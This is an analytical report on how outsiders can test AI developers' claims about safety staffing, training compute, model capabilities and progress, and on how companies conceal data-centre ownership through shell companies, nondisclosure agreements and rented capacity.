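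The promise was ambiguous. It could have meant a fifth of the 2023 capacity in each of the four years, a twentieth in each year, or very little until a large amount at the end. Under the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing by May 2024 without breaking its promise, because the four years run until July 2027. The promise also covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's computing power had since grown twentyfold, a fifth of the old amount would be 1% of the new total.

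Public evidence could not have settled the matter even with a clear definition. A chip running an alignment experiment can be in the same data center as one training a product, and it draws about the same power. Suppliers' filings can show how much computing a developer buys, but not which team uses it. Published papers seldom report all the computing behind them, and they leave out failed experiments. OpenAI's internal records of who used which chips would answer most of the question, though someone would still have to decide whether making a chatbot follow instructions counts as alignment or product development.

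The best public evidence came from people who had worked there. Leike's statement was first-hand, and the people who spoke to Fortune could describe decisions that left no public record. But the team had lost an internal argument over resources, so its members also had a stake in the dispute.

### What departures are worth

Since then, more people have left OpenAI and Anthropic in public disagreement, and some of them are good witnesses. Outsiders can treat a departure as a sign that something is wrong or as a chance to hear from someone with inside knowledge. To treat it as a sign, they need a base rate, meaning the number of people who would have left anyway.

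Suppose 15% of safety staff change jobs in an ordinary year. About 56 of the 373 people in Olson's count would then leave each year, or nearly five a month, even if every company were well run. OpenAI, with 200 safety staff, would lose an average of 30 a year, or 2.5 a month. If people decide independently, four or more would leave in about one month in four by chance alone. Seven or more would leave in only about one month in 70, so a month like that would be worth investigating.

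The 15% is invented, and nobody outside the companies knows the real figure. News coverage is a poor substitute because reporters write about researchers who resign with a warning, not those who leave to start a company or look after a child, and they seldom cover new hires. The compiler of an early list of safety-minded people who had left OpenAI warned that it did not track recruits in the same way. A team can lose 30 people in a year and still grow if it hires 40. It would be fairest to compare safety staff with other researchers at the same company, because a high departure rate in both groups may only mean that rivals are offering more money.

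When someone leaves a developer, it also matters whether they worked on safety. According to *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026), Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 in a post on X that warned of AI's dangers and drew 159 million views. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic researching pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, so counting the resignation as a loss of safety staff would be a mistake. Coxon's job makes the warning more interesting in one respect, because someone who helped make the models more capable had less professional interest in stressing the dangers than a safety researcher might.

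David Robinson worked much more directly on OpenAI's safety claims, leading transparency work on the company's safety team, according to Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026). The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) says Robinson had spent three and a half years there and led the safety reports for 12 launches. In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, Robinson wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

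Robinson's resignation is one departure among 200 safety staff, which is almost no evidence of anything. Robinson's testimony deserves more weight, because Robinson wrote the reports and would know how much time the company allowed for them. It is still limited evidence about staffing, since the complaint was about culture and pace, and a company can have a large safety team and habitually hurry it.

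Six days after the essay, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI accused the three of a breach of trust, said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and denied firing them over safety concerns or for speaking out. The three disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job.

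The dismissals removed about 1.5% of OpenAI's safety staff. They do not fit the calculation above well, because one investigation led to all three, making them closer to one event than to three independent decisions. The two accounts largely agree on what happened but differ on whether the researchers' conduct broke a reasonable rule. An outsider would need to read the policy and the messages to judge that. Each side also has an interest in its own version, because OpenAI has a reputation and possible legal claims to protect and the researchers have careers to rebuild.

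The main effect of the dismissals may be that outsiders hear less from OpenAI's staff in future. The three warned that their treatment could discourage colleagues from raising concerns and from working with independent experts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Fires Three AI Safety Researchers* (2026). If they are right, a year without public complaints will be weaker evidence that OpenAI's safety staff are content.

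## How far can public traces test claims about what models can do, and when?

Claims about what a model can do are hard to check because the best public evidence covers computing power, while ability also depends on data and methods, which leave few traces outside the company. An outsider can calculate how much computation a data center could put into a model, and can sometimes test what the model produces.

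### From chips to training computation

Training computation is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model:

training computation = chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds of training

Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical speed that the training run achieves. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and faulty ones interrupt the run.

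The first cluster at Colossus 2, with its 110,000 GB200 chips, makes a good example. Epoch AI puts it at 278,000 H100-equivalents, which works out at about 5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second for each chip. Assume 35% utilisation and 90 days of training:

110,000 × 5 × 10¹⁵ = 5.5 × 10²⁰ operations per second at full speed

5.5 × 10²⁰ × 0.35 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. At this rate, a training run on the cluster would pass that threshold in about 14 hours.

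Misreading the chip's name could double the result, because Nvidia sells a "GB200 superchip" that contains two of the chips counted here, as Epoch AI points out. The power figure in SpaceX's S-1 shows that the filing counts single chips, since 1.91 kilowatts is about right for one chip and its share of the server but too little for two.

The other inputs are harder to pin down from outside:

| Input | Low case | Worked example | High case |
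|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the chips on one run | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Utilisation | 20% | 35% | 50% |
| Days of training | 30 | 90 | 180 |
| Total operations | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 1.5 × 10²⁷ | 4.3 × 10²⁷ |

The low and high cases differ by a factor of 30, although the number of chips is the same in both.

The worked example is best read as an upper limit on what one 90-day run at that utilisation could use, because it assumes that every chip worked on a single model throughout. In practice, developers also use their clusters to run finished models for customers and try out ideas on small models, and they abandon runs that go wrong. Epoch AI lists Anthropic, Cursor and SpaceX's own AI business as the three users of Colossus 2.

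Work can also move between models without any outward sign. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI tightened security around its Astra model. OpenAI reports that the computing power allocated to experiments with models of that class fell by 59.2% over the following week. About 85% of the freed computing power went to other models, so the total for the workloads it analysed hardly changed. A thermal image of the data centres would probably have looked the same before and after.

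An upper limit can still show that a claim is false. If a developer with only this cluster said it had used 10²⁸ operations to train a model in 90 days, the chips would have had to run at 234% of their maximum speed for the claim to be true. But a developer may spread one training run over several sites, so an investigator has to add up the computing capacity of all the sites it could have used before calling the claim false.

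### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The same arithmetic can test a claim about cost. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that training the model took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for China. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.576 million. In January 2025, many people took this as the full cost of catching up with the best American models, and Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value in a day.

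To check the chip-hours, an outsider needs the size of the model and the amount of text it learned from. V3 uses 37 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, for each token, which is a word or part of one. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, and the main stage, pretraining, took 2.664 million of the chip-hours:

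needed: 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

available at full speed: 2.664 million × 3,600 seconds × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations

utilisation: 3.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ 1.9 × 10²⁵ ≈ 17%

That figure is believable. DeepSeek did only part of the work in 8-bit arithmetic, and utilisation measured against the chips' 16-bit speed is 35%. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips, which would take 54 days to supply 2.664 million chip-hours. This is consistent with its report that pretraining took less than two months.

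This check can catch only a figure that is impossibly low. If DeepSeek had really used twice as many chip-hours, utilisation would have been about 9%, which is poor but possible. Outsiders can count the parameters because the company published the model, but they have to take DeepSeek's word for the number of tokens.

DeepSeek stated that the $5.576 million excluded its earlier research and experiments. The figure also excluded salaries and the price of buying the chips. In *DeepSeek Debates*, published in January 2025, SemiAnalysis estimated that the company had spent well over $500 million on chips during its history, about 90 times that figure. DeepSeek's claim about its final training run was plausible, but the run was a small part of the cost of developing the model.

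### Why computing power is a poor guide to ability

Even an exact figure for training computation would leave an outsider unsure what the model can do, because developers keep getting more out of each operation. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes three estimates of how fast this happens. They imply that the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halves every six to eight months. Over two years:

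halving every 8 months: 3 halvings, or 8 times less computation

halving every 6 months: 4 halvings, or 16 times less

If a model needs all 110,000 chips for 90 days now, a developer could match it two years later with between 7,000 and 14,000 of them.

Much of the improvement may come from better data, which can't be seen in permits or satellite images. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on different combinations of public methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. At their largest scale, newer data reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12, and newer methods by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, they total about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. That is slower than the estimates above, possibly because leading developers keep their best methods and data private. The experiments were also tiny, using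 10¹⁹ operations or fewer, while the worked example for Colossus 2 has about 150 million times as many.

The price of using a finished model has fallen faster still. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The cost fell much faster in one of its examples, where scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test went from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later, a 750-fold drop. Outsiders therefore can't tell how capable a model is from the number of chips serving customers unless they also know when the developer made it.

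Comparing developers by their data centres can also mislead. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher and author, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December the best model with downloadable weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on the market. American export rules limit the chips that Chinese developers can buy, so someone comparing known sites would probably have expected a wider gap. The benchmarks may understate the gap, since a developer can tune a model for well-known tests or train it on a rival's answers. Raschka's comparison also leaves out any models that the leading companies have not released.

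Outsiders can still use a company's computing power to reject extreme claims. A company with 1,000 such chips would need 27 years to match the 90-day run in the worked example, so outsiders would have reason to doubt a claim that it had just done so from scratch, unless it had a very good explanation.

### The Riemann hypothesis

A published result that others can check is much better evidence of a model's ability than a chip count, however high. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), Alpöge found it with the company's model, Claude.

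The proof came as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument, so readers don't have to understand those lines or trust Anthropic. They only have to check a much shorter amount of material to confirm that the final theorem really is the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof adds no assumptions beyond the ordinary axioms of mathematics. The hypothesis is that every zero of the Riemann zeta function, apart from the ones at negative even numbers, has a real part of exactly one half. Lean's community certified the proof the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside the company, describes further checks that also confirmed a 76,000-line version posted five days after the first.

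Nobody can run a similar check on how much of the work Claude did. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Alpöge describing how he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". A machine must have written almost all of the proof's 17 million lines, because one person writing 100 lines a day would need 466 years. But the decisive idea in a proof can fit on a page, and the Lean code would look the same whether Alpöge or Claude came up with it. Alpöge's account is first-hand and he acknowledges a human role, which makes it more believable, but he works for the company that sells Claude.

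A single proof shows that a person and a model together could solve a problem at least once, by a certain date, but not how many other attempts failed. The complete record of prompts and answers would show more. Outside mathematicians could learn still more by giving the same model other open problems and recording how much help it needs and how often it fails.

### An enzyme that two teams found

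Biology has no equivalent of Lean. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists use to edit genes. The search took almost 20,000 agent-hours, about as many hours as one person works in ten years of full-time employment, although an agent may achieve much more or less in an hour than a biologist does.

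Other scientists can look up the DNA sequences and judge whether they resemble CRISPR. Finding out what the enzymes do takes laboratory work, and as of early October nobody knew.

The public argument was about who had found the system first. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude (*Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 2026). He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic replied that it does not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team cannot read them (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, New York Times, 2026).

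Coincidence is a reasonable explanation, because two teams searching the same databases for the same kind of enzyme may well find the same one. Mestre's explanation is also reasonable. The announcement and the sequences would be the same in either case, so studying the enzyme won't show which explanation is right. Anthropic's records of the instructions it gave the agents might show that, as might the Copenhagen team's dated conversations with Claude, but both are private.

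Half of this dispute did not arise over the Riemann proof because nobody had a proof to copy. A result is therefore stronger evidence of a model's ability if many people had looked for it in public and failed. If few people had looked for it, an outsider needs to know what the model had already seen and who chose where to search.

### The cryptography announcement

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced an ability that outsiders could not test. In *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, they reported that each, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers.

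Withholding the method is sensible if the weaknesses are real, because publishing it would help attackers. But a company that had found very little could give the same reason for publishing nothing, so outsiders have to rely on how other people behaved.

The best support came from Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery is new and valid and concerns algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The agency employs people who can judge such mathematics, has nothing to sell, and would embarrass itself by endorsing a mistake. It would be unlikely to call a finding "valid" if it thought the finding was false or trivial, so its statement deserves a high likelihood ratio.

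But the confirmation covers less than the companies announced. The United States had briefed the agency, and nothing public shows whether the agency reproduced the result or relied on American experts. The agency also confirmed only that there was a weakness in cryptography. Even a complete check of the mathematics would not show whether a model found the weakness alone in an hour or with a team of cryptographers over six months.

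The companies also brought forward their own switch to the newer standards, to the first half of 2027. Engineers have to replace software across the companies' systems, but they would have had to do so eventually, so the only added burden is doing it sooner. So far, the companies have only promised to meet the new date. They would also have a reason to hurry even if their own finding were modest, because on 2 December the US National Security Agency had urged the most sensitive American networks to speed up the same change. That warning isn't independent evidence either, because the companies had told the government about their finding before they told the public.

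Outsiders will be able to check part of the promise. Anyone who connects to a company's website can see which encryption methods its servers offer and what kind of digital signature is on its certificate. Outsiders can't run the same test on internal systems, such as those that store the models.

Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) relays an early Financial Times report that the finding does not break RSA-2048, a standard that banks and other online services use. A company that has to keep a method secret can make later verification easier by publishing a hash of the document describing it, a short fingerprint that reveals nothing about the contents. When the company releases the document, anyone can check that it matches the hash, which confirms that the company had the method when it published the hash.

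### If AI does the engineering, why hire engineers?

AI developers also make claims about how much of their own work AI does. OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Counted in hours, agents were doing about three-quarters of the work (3.1 ÷ 4.1). Recruitment seems a natural test of such a claim, since a company whose AI writes its software should need fewer engineers.

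OpenAI kept recruiting. In March, it reportedly planned to reach about 8,000 staff by the end of the year, nearly double its headcount at the time. That month, Denain and Hutcheson found ten open product and engineering roles at OpenAI for improving Codex, its coding agent, and five at Anthropic for Claude Code, although these tools are supposed to replace people in such roles.

Adverts and hiring plans from March are too early to contradict a claim about August. OpenAI also reports that before June, total agent running time was still below total human labour. Anthropic's advert for chip engineers is from August, so its date fits better, but designing chips is not the work that coding agents do best.

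Even hiring at the right time would be weak evidence, because cheaper engineering can lead a company to want more of it. In an invented example, a developer has 1,000 engineers, and AI takes over three-quarters of every task:

same amount of work: 1,000 × 0.25 = 250 engineers needed

eight times as much work: 1,000 × 8 × 0.25 = 2,000 engineers needed

The company would double its engineering staff while AI did most of the engineering. A developer that adds chips, devices and robots to its products may have enough new work to account for even an eightfold increase.

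Recruitment also shifts toward work that AI does badly. OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the main bottleneck. In March, Anthropic was seeking an engineer to direct the outside firms that design cooling for its data centres, and OpenAI had seven robotics openings. The planned 8,000 staff also include salespeople and others whose numbers depend little on who writes the code.

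The likelihood ratio gives a rough measure of how much continued hiring counts against the claim. Suppose 95% of fast-growing developers would keep hiring engineers if AI did little of their engineering, and 80% would if AI did most of it. The ratio is then 0.8 ÷ 0.95, or 0.84, so someone who gave the claim a 50% chance should lower that only to 46%. It would be better evidence for the claim if a developer stopped advertising for programmers while its product range kept growing. Investigators could look for that in the daily archives of careers pages.

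An agent-workday measures how long the software ran. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported the much stronger claim that agents "produce more than three days of research output" for each day that people work. An agent that spends eight hours on a bug and fails to fix it adds a full workday to OpenAI's figure but produces no output.

### What outsiders could see when the forecast came due

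OpenAI's goal of an automated research intern by September 2026 is a good test of how to check a forecast, because the date has passed. On 6 September, OpenAI announced that it had met the goal. Gear Live (2026) objected that the company had itself set, defined, measured and graded the target.

The announcement alone is weak evidence. OpenAI published the definition in the same post as the result and had internal figures on many kinds of agent use to choose from, so it could probably have written a similar post if its agents had been somewhat worse.

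The figures in the post are more useful, though most of them describe activity. When researchers were ranked by their use of agents, the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day, and those at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, $600 a day comes to $150,000, which suggests that OpenAI thinks the agents are worth having. But these figures are based on customer prices, so OpenAI's own costs are probably lower, and its researchers don't pay for the computing themselves.

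Experiments per researcher also reached a record in August. OpenAI notes that its computing power had grown considerably, which could have raised the number by itself.

The most relevant figures are the success rates, which OpenAI reports generally rose between January and July. An AI system judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. If hard tasks are more likely to have uncertain outcomes, leaving out those cases makes the agents look better. OpenAI also discloses in the post how often people had to step in, and that agents do very little high-level planning. Those admissions deserve more trust than the headline claim because they weaken OpenAI's case.

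News reports sometimes made the evidence sound stronger than it was. Kahn wrote that several teams had stopped holding office hours for researchers with technical problems, but according to OpenAI, attendance had fallen at several teams' office hours and one team had stopped holding them.

Outsiders could also have tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had started to release publicly a few days earlier. They could have given it research problems that would take a skilled person a few days and counted the successes. If Astra had failed, that would not have refuted OpenAI's claim, since the company's researchers use internal tools and may have better models. Such tests are also becoming less informative, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update from the evaluation group METR, that the capabilities that matter for AI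 research are getting harder to measure.

Access to the company doesn't remove the difficulty. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers a similar question with far more inside information than the public has. To avoid helping competitors, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about what it meant.

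OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, so there is time to agree on a test. For example, outside scientists could choose 20 research projects, each about a month's work for a skilled person, and the target would count as met if an OpenAI system completed at least ten of them without help by 31 March 2028. OpenAI might reasonably object to any of those numbers, but an objection would be easier to take seriously before the date than after it.

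### OpenAI's pretraining record

In November, OpenAI released its record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, and the record goes back much further than the company's figures on agents. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to use the measure when they agree on safety limits.

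Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. At each point in the text, take the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. Take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, then average them:

loss = average of −ln(probability given to the correct next token)

A perfect predictor would score 0. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Reversing the logarithm gives the typical probability each model assigned to the correct token: 37% for GPT-3.5, 40% for GPT-4 and 47% for the model at 0.76.

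In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, published by METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's released models, excluding an internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown, because each further reduction in loss takes a larger increase in computation than the last.

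In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a less dramatic explanation, arguing that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up its pretraining and then caught up. gw cites OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. This explanation fits the record, in which the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

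If the model at 0.76 dates from about autumn 2026, the average fall since GPT-4 came out in March 2023 is easy to work out:

(0.91 − 0.76) ÷ 3.5 years ≈ 0.043 a year

That is twice the slow rate but well under a third of the fast one, so a delay followed by a recovery could explain much of the change in slope. Next year's models should help show whether OpenAI was only catching up or pretraining research really has accelerated. If OpenAI was only catching up, the decline should slow once the company has used its backlog of ideas. Otherwise, it should continue.

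Outsiders can redo METR's fit from the published chart but not the measurements, because the test text comes from OpenAI's own codebase. OpenAI concedes that there isn't much of this text. Mowshowitz worries that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could distort comparisons between them. He also reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects the shape of the graph is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

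The record shows OpenAI making almost no progress in pretraining for nearly three years, which a company inventing a flattering curve would probably have left out. Pachocki acknowledges that the record also gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. This is a weaker reason to believe it, because false figures would mislead competitors instead of helping them.

On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) published a curve for Anthropic's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and this curve also falls over time. The two companies' scores aren't directly comparable because differences in test text and tokens change the numbers.

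Loss is also an incomplete measure of ability, because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities, according to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026). The sharp change in 2026 doesn't appear in two such indices. To explain this discrepancy, METR hypothesised on 5 December that models may differ in how much they gain from producing longer outputs, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The loss alone is far from enough evidence to conclude that OpenAI's models were becoming more capable seven times as fast.

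The record is even less useful for predicting particular abilities. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI now expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. At the pace since February, the loss would fall from 0.76 to that range in five or six months. Outsiders will know when it does only if OpenAI publishes the measurement, and they will have to decide for themselves which capabilities count as transformative.

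## How can firms hide or distort these signals, and what deters them?

If a public trace doesn't match what a company has said, and the outsider hasn't made a mistake, there are three likely explanations. The company may be keeping a lawful secret, as businesses do when they buy land anonymously. It may have been too optimistic and announced something before it was true. Or it may be deceiving people, with a statement it knows is false or a trace meant to mislead.

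Outsiders can seldom tell optimism from deception, because the difference depends on what the company's managers knew. The Federation of American Scientists calls Khazna's premature announcement about its steel structures "optimistic or strategically timed". It lists changed plans, unexpected delays and deliberate obfuscation as reasons why such announcements can be wrong. Satellite images would look the same in each case. Internal emails might show what the managers knew, but outsiders usually see those only if a court or regulator obtains them.

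### Owners behind shell companies

Secrecy is much better documented than deception. Quartz (2026) describes how developers usually buy land for a data centre. The developer sets up a shell company to buy the land or an option on it, and may send an intermediary to negotiate with the seller. Local officials sign a nondisclosure agreement that forbids them to reveal what they learn.

Meta used this method in Beaver Dam, a Wisconsin city of 16,000 people, for a $1 billion data centre. Wisconsin Watch, a nonprofit newsroom, reconstructed the sequence:

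| Date | Event | What a resident could have learned |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | The city's development corporation signs an NDA with Balloonist LLC | Nothing |
| July 2024 | The council approves an agreement with Degas LLC | The name of a shell company |
| November 2024 | The council creates a special tax district for the site | That it was for a data centre, but only from the agreement itself |
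| February 2025 | The development corporation announces a "potential data center project" | The purpose, but not the owner |
| April 2025 | A news report names Meta as the likely owner | The owner, unconfirmed |
| December 2025 | Meta confirms it | The owner |

The owner's name stayed secret for 16 months, until a reporter revealed it. The delay was a serious loss for residents, because the council had already made its main decisions by then. The delay matters less to someone measuring Meta's computing power, since the site will not open until 2027.

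A careful reader of council papers could have learned of the project earlier. The agenda and minutes for November 2024 did not mention a data centre, but the attached agreement did. In Menomonie, another Wisconsin city, officials signed an NDA with Balloonist in February 2024. Two months later, the council changed its land-use rules so that "warehousing" included data centres. The city announced the project 15 months after that change. Investigators should read the attachments as well as the minutes, and watch for changes to zoning definitions.

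The city of Piqua, Ohio, signed an NDA with J5 LLC, which planned a 600-acre data centre, and approved a tax abatement while residents did not know who was behind the company. J5's home state, Delaware, does not require such companies to name their managers, but J5 also had a branch in Nevada, which does. Hunterbrook Media's *Meta Secretly Behind $1B Ohio Data Center Facing Community Pushback* reports that the Nevada filing gives the address of a building at Meta's headquarters and names as manager David Kling, who had been a senior lawyer at Meta when it was called Facebook. Meta did not respond to the reporter's questions, but the filing leaves little doubt that it is behind J5.

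Hunterbrook Media also looked for other shell companies with the same signatory, Pamela Gregorski, who works for a firm that registers companies for clients. A database listed her as an officer of 78 companies. Only six had a link to data centres, so her name alone is weak evidence of what a company does. Two of the six, J5 and Hatchbo, have no confirmed owner. Meta owns the other four, which makes it a reasonable guess for Hatchbo, though four cases are too few to be sure.

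In Hermantown, Minnesota, an NDA stopped the city from sharing information about Google's proposed 1.8 million-square-foot data centre until someone made a public records request, according to the Minnesota House of Representatives. In Rosemount, also in Minnesota, officials called Meta's data centre "Project Bigfoot" for more than a year, and Meta worked through a company called Jimnist LLC, the Star Tribune reports. Meta revealed its involvement in 2023.

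### Why companies want secrecy, and who is giving it up

NDAs are common in data centre deals. AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of Nondisclosure Agreements in Data Center Development Deals* counts them in 25 of the 31 Virginia localities that have a data centre or a proposal for one. Wisconsin Watch reports the same numbers for projects rather than localities, so one of the two has probably misdescribed the count. In Wisconsin, officials signed NDAs for four of seven major projects.

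Data center developers have ordinary reasons for wanting nondisclosure agreements, and none requires an intention to mislead people about AI. Saxena (2026), in *Nondisclosure Agreements Are Routine. Why Are They Controversial for Data Centers?*, cites Stacie McDonald, whose firm helps developers deal with residents. She says a developer is usually still comparing towns and doesn't want each of them to know which other sites it is considering. It may also want to protect its financing, future tenants and engineering designs. Tom's Hardware's *Many talks between data center developers and local governments* reports another reason, the fear of breaking insider trading rules.

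Public anger has made secrecy more damaging to firms. Microsoft announced in *Putting communities first* in March 2026 that it would stop using NDAs with local governments. Amazon followed in October and OpenAI in November, though OpenAI kept narrow protections for confidential business information. Saxena does not list Meta, which used the shell companies in three of the cases above, among the companies that have dropped NDAs.

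The pledges do not always cover a company's partners. An OpenAI project in Wisconsin, which appears to be the $15 billion data centre at Port Washington, is still covered by two confidentiality agreements that its partners signed with a state development agency. The city had told Wisconsin Watch that it had signed no such agreement, which can be true even though the state agency had signed two. An investigator should ask every public body involved, and ask about partners by name.

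Legislators have made less progress. By August 2026, they had introduced bills against these agreements in more than a dozen states, but only Delaware's legislature had passed a data centre transparency measure, according to *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success* (Miller, 2026). Florida considered a ban, but the bill that WUSF (2026) described in May lets cities and counties keep proposals secret for up to 12 months.

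Banning NDAs would not end the secrecy. The village of DeForest, Wisconsin, had no NDA, but its staff were discussing strategy with the developer QTS seven months before the public announcement. Opponents learned this from emails they obtained.

### Capacity rented through other companies

A developer that rents computing power doesn't need a shell company to hide its role, because it doesn't own the data centre. Epoch AI warns on its website that such deals are sometimes secret, 404 Media reports. In Rapides Parish, Louisiana, local officials negotiated under NDAs with Applied Digital, according to Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026). Residents now know Applied Digital is involved, but it leases its data centres to other companies, so they can't tell from its name whose models will run there.

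Suppliers' filings are the most likely place to find a clue. Solaris Energy Infrastructure, which rents out power equipment, told its investors that Hatchbo had agreed to rent 500 MW of it for ten years. Solaris described Hatchbo only as an affiliate of an investment-grade global technology company working in AI computing. An outsider could learn that some large company had secured the equipment, but not which company or where the equipment would go.

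Renting a data center hides who is using it, even when the company isn't trying to hide. Developers rent because it is quicker than building, and there is no known case of a developer renting mainly to mislead people about its size.

### Traces that a company could fake

The table shows how a company could distort each kind of trace. "No known case" means that no AI developer is known to have done it. This is weak evidence that none has, because a successful deception would look like ordinary business.

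| Trace | How to distort it | Cost | What could expose it | Used so far? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's name | Shell company | A few hundred dollars, plus lawyers | Filings in other states, shared signatories | Yes, by Meta and others |
| Council records | NDA with officials | Legal fees and public anger | Records requests, attachments, reporters | Yes, widely |
| User of the chips | Renting through a third party | The supplier's profit margin | Suppliers' filings | Renting is common; no known case aimed at misleading |
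| Power requests | Applying for more than the company needs | From $100,000 in Texas; far more in Ohio | Totals by owner, signed contracts | Speculators do it; no known case aimed at outside checkers |
| Job adverts | Advertising work that the company doesn't plan | Almost nothing | No matching hires in staff profiles | No known case |
| Safety staffing | Giving other staff safety titles | Almost nothing | Old profiles, research papers, former staff | No known case |
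| Cooling and substations | Building equipment for chips that never come | Up to hundreds of millions of dollars | Utility records, thermal images | No known case |

Speculative and duplicate power requests already lengthen the queues, though applicants file them to get a place in line rather than to build a reputation. A developer could use the same kind of cheap request to support a boast. If it told investors that it had applied for 5 GW, the statement would be true but would reveal almost nothing about what it could build. A signed contract in Ohio would be an expensive way to support such a boast, because customers there must pay for at least 85% of the capacity they contract for, even if they use less.

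Job adverts would be easier to misuse. A company could post ten jobs for chip designers to worry a supplier during a price negotiation, then take them down. Outsiders would struggle to tell these from the ghost jobs, which employers don't intend to fill, that are posted for other reasons. The best test is whether anyone with the right skills joins the company in the following year.

Relabelling staff needs no advert at all. In an invented example, a company with 2,000 employees has 50 people researching safety. It moves 150 content moderators and security engineers into a new "safety" division:

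before: 50 ÷ 2,000 = 2.5%

after: 200 ÷ 2,000 = 10%

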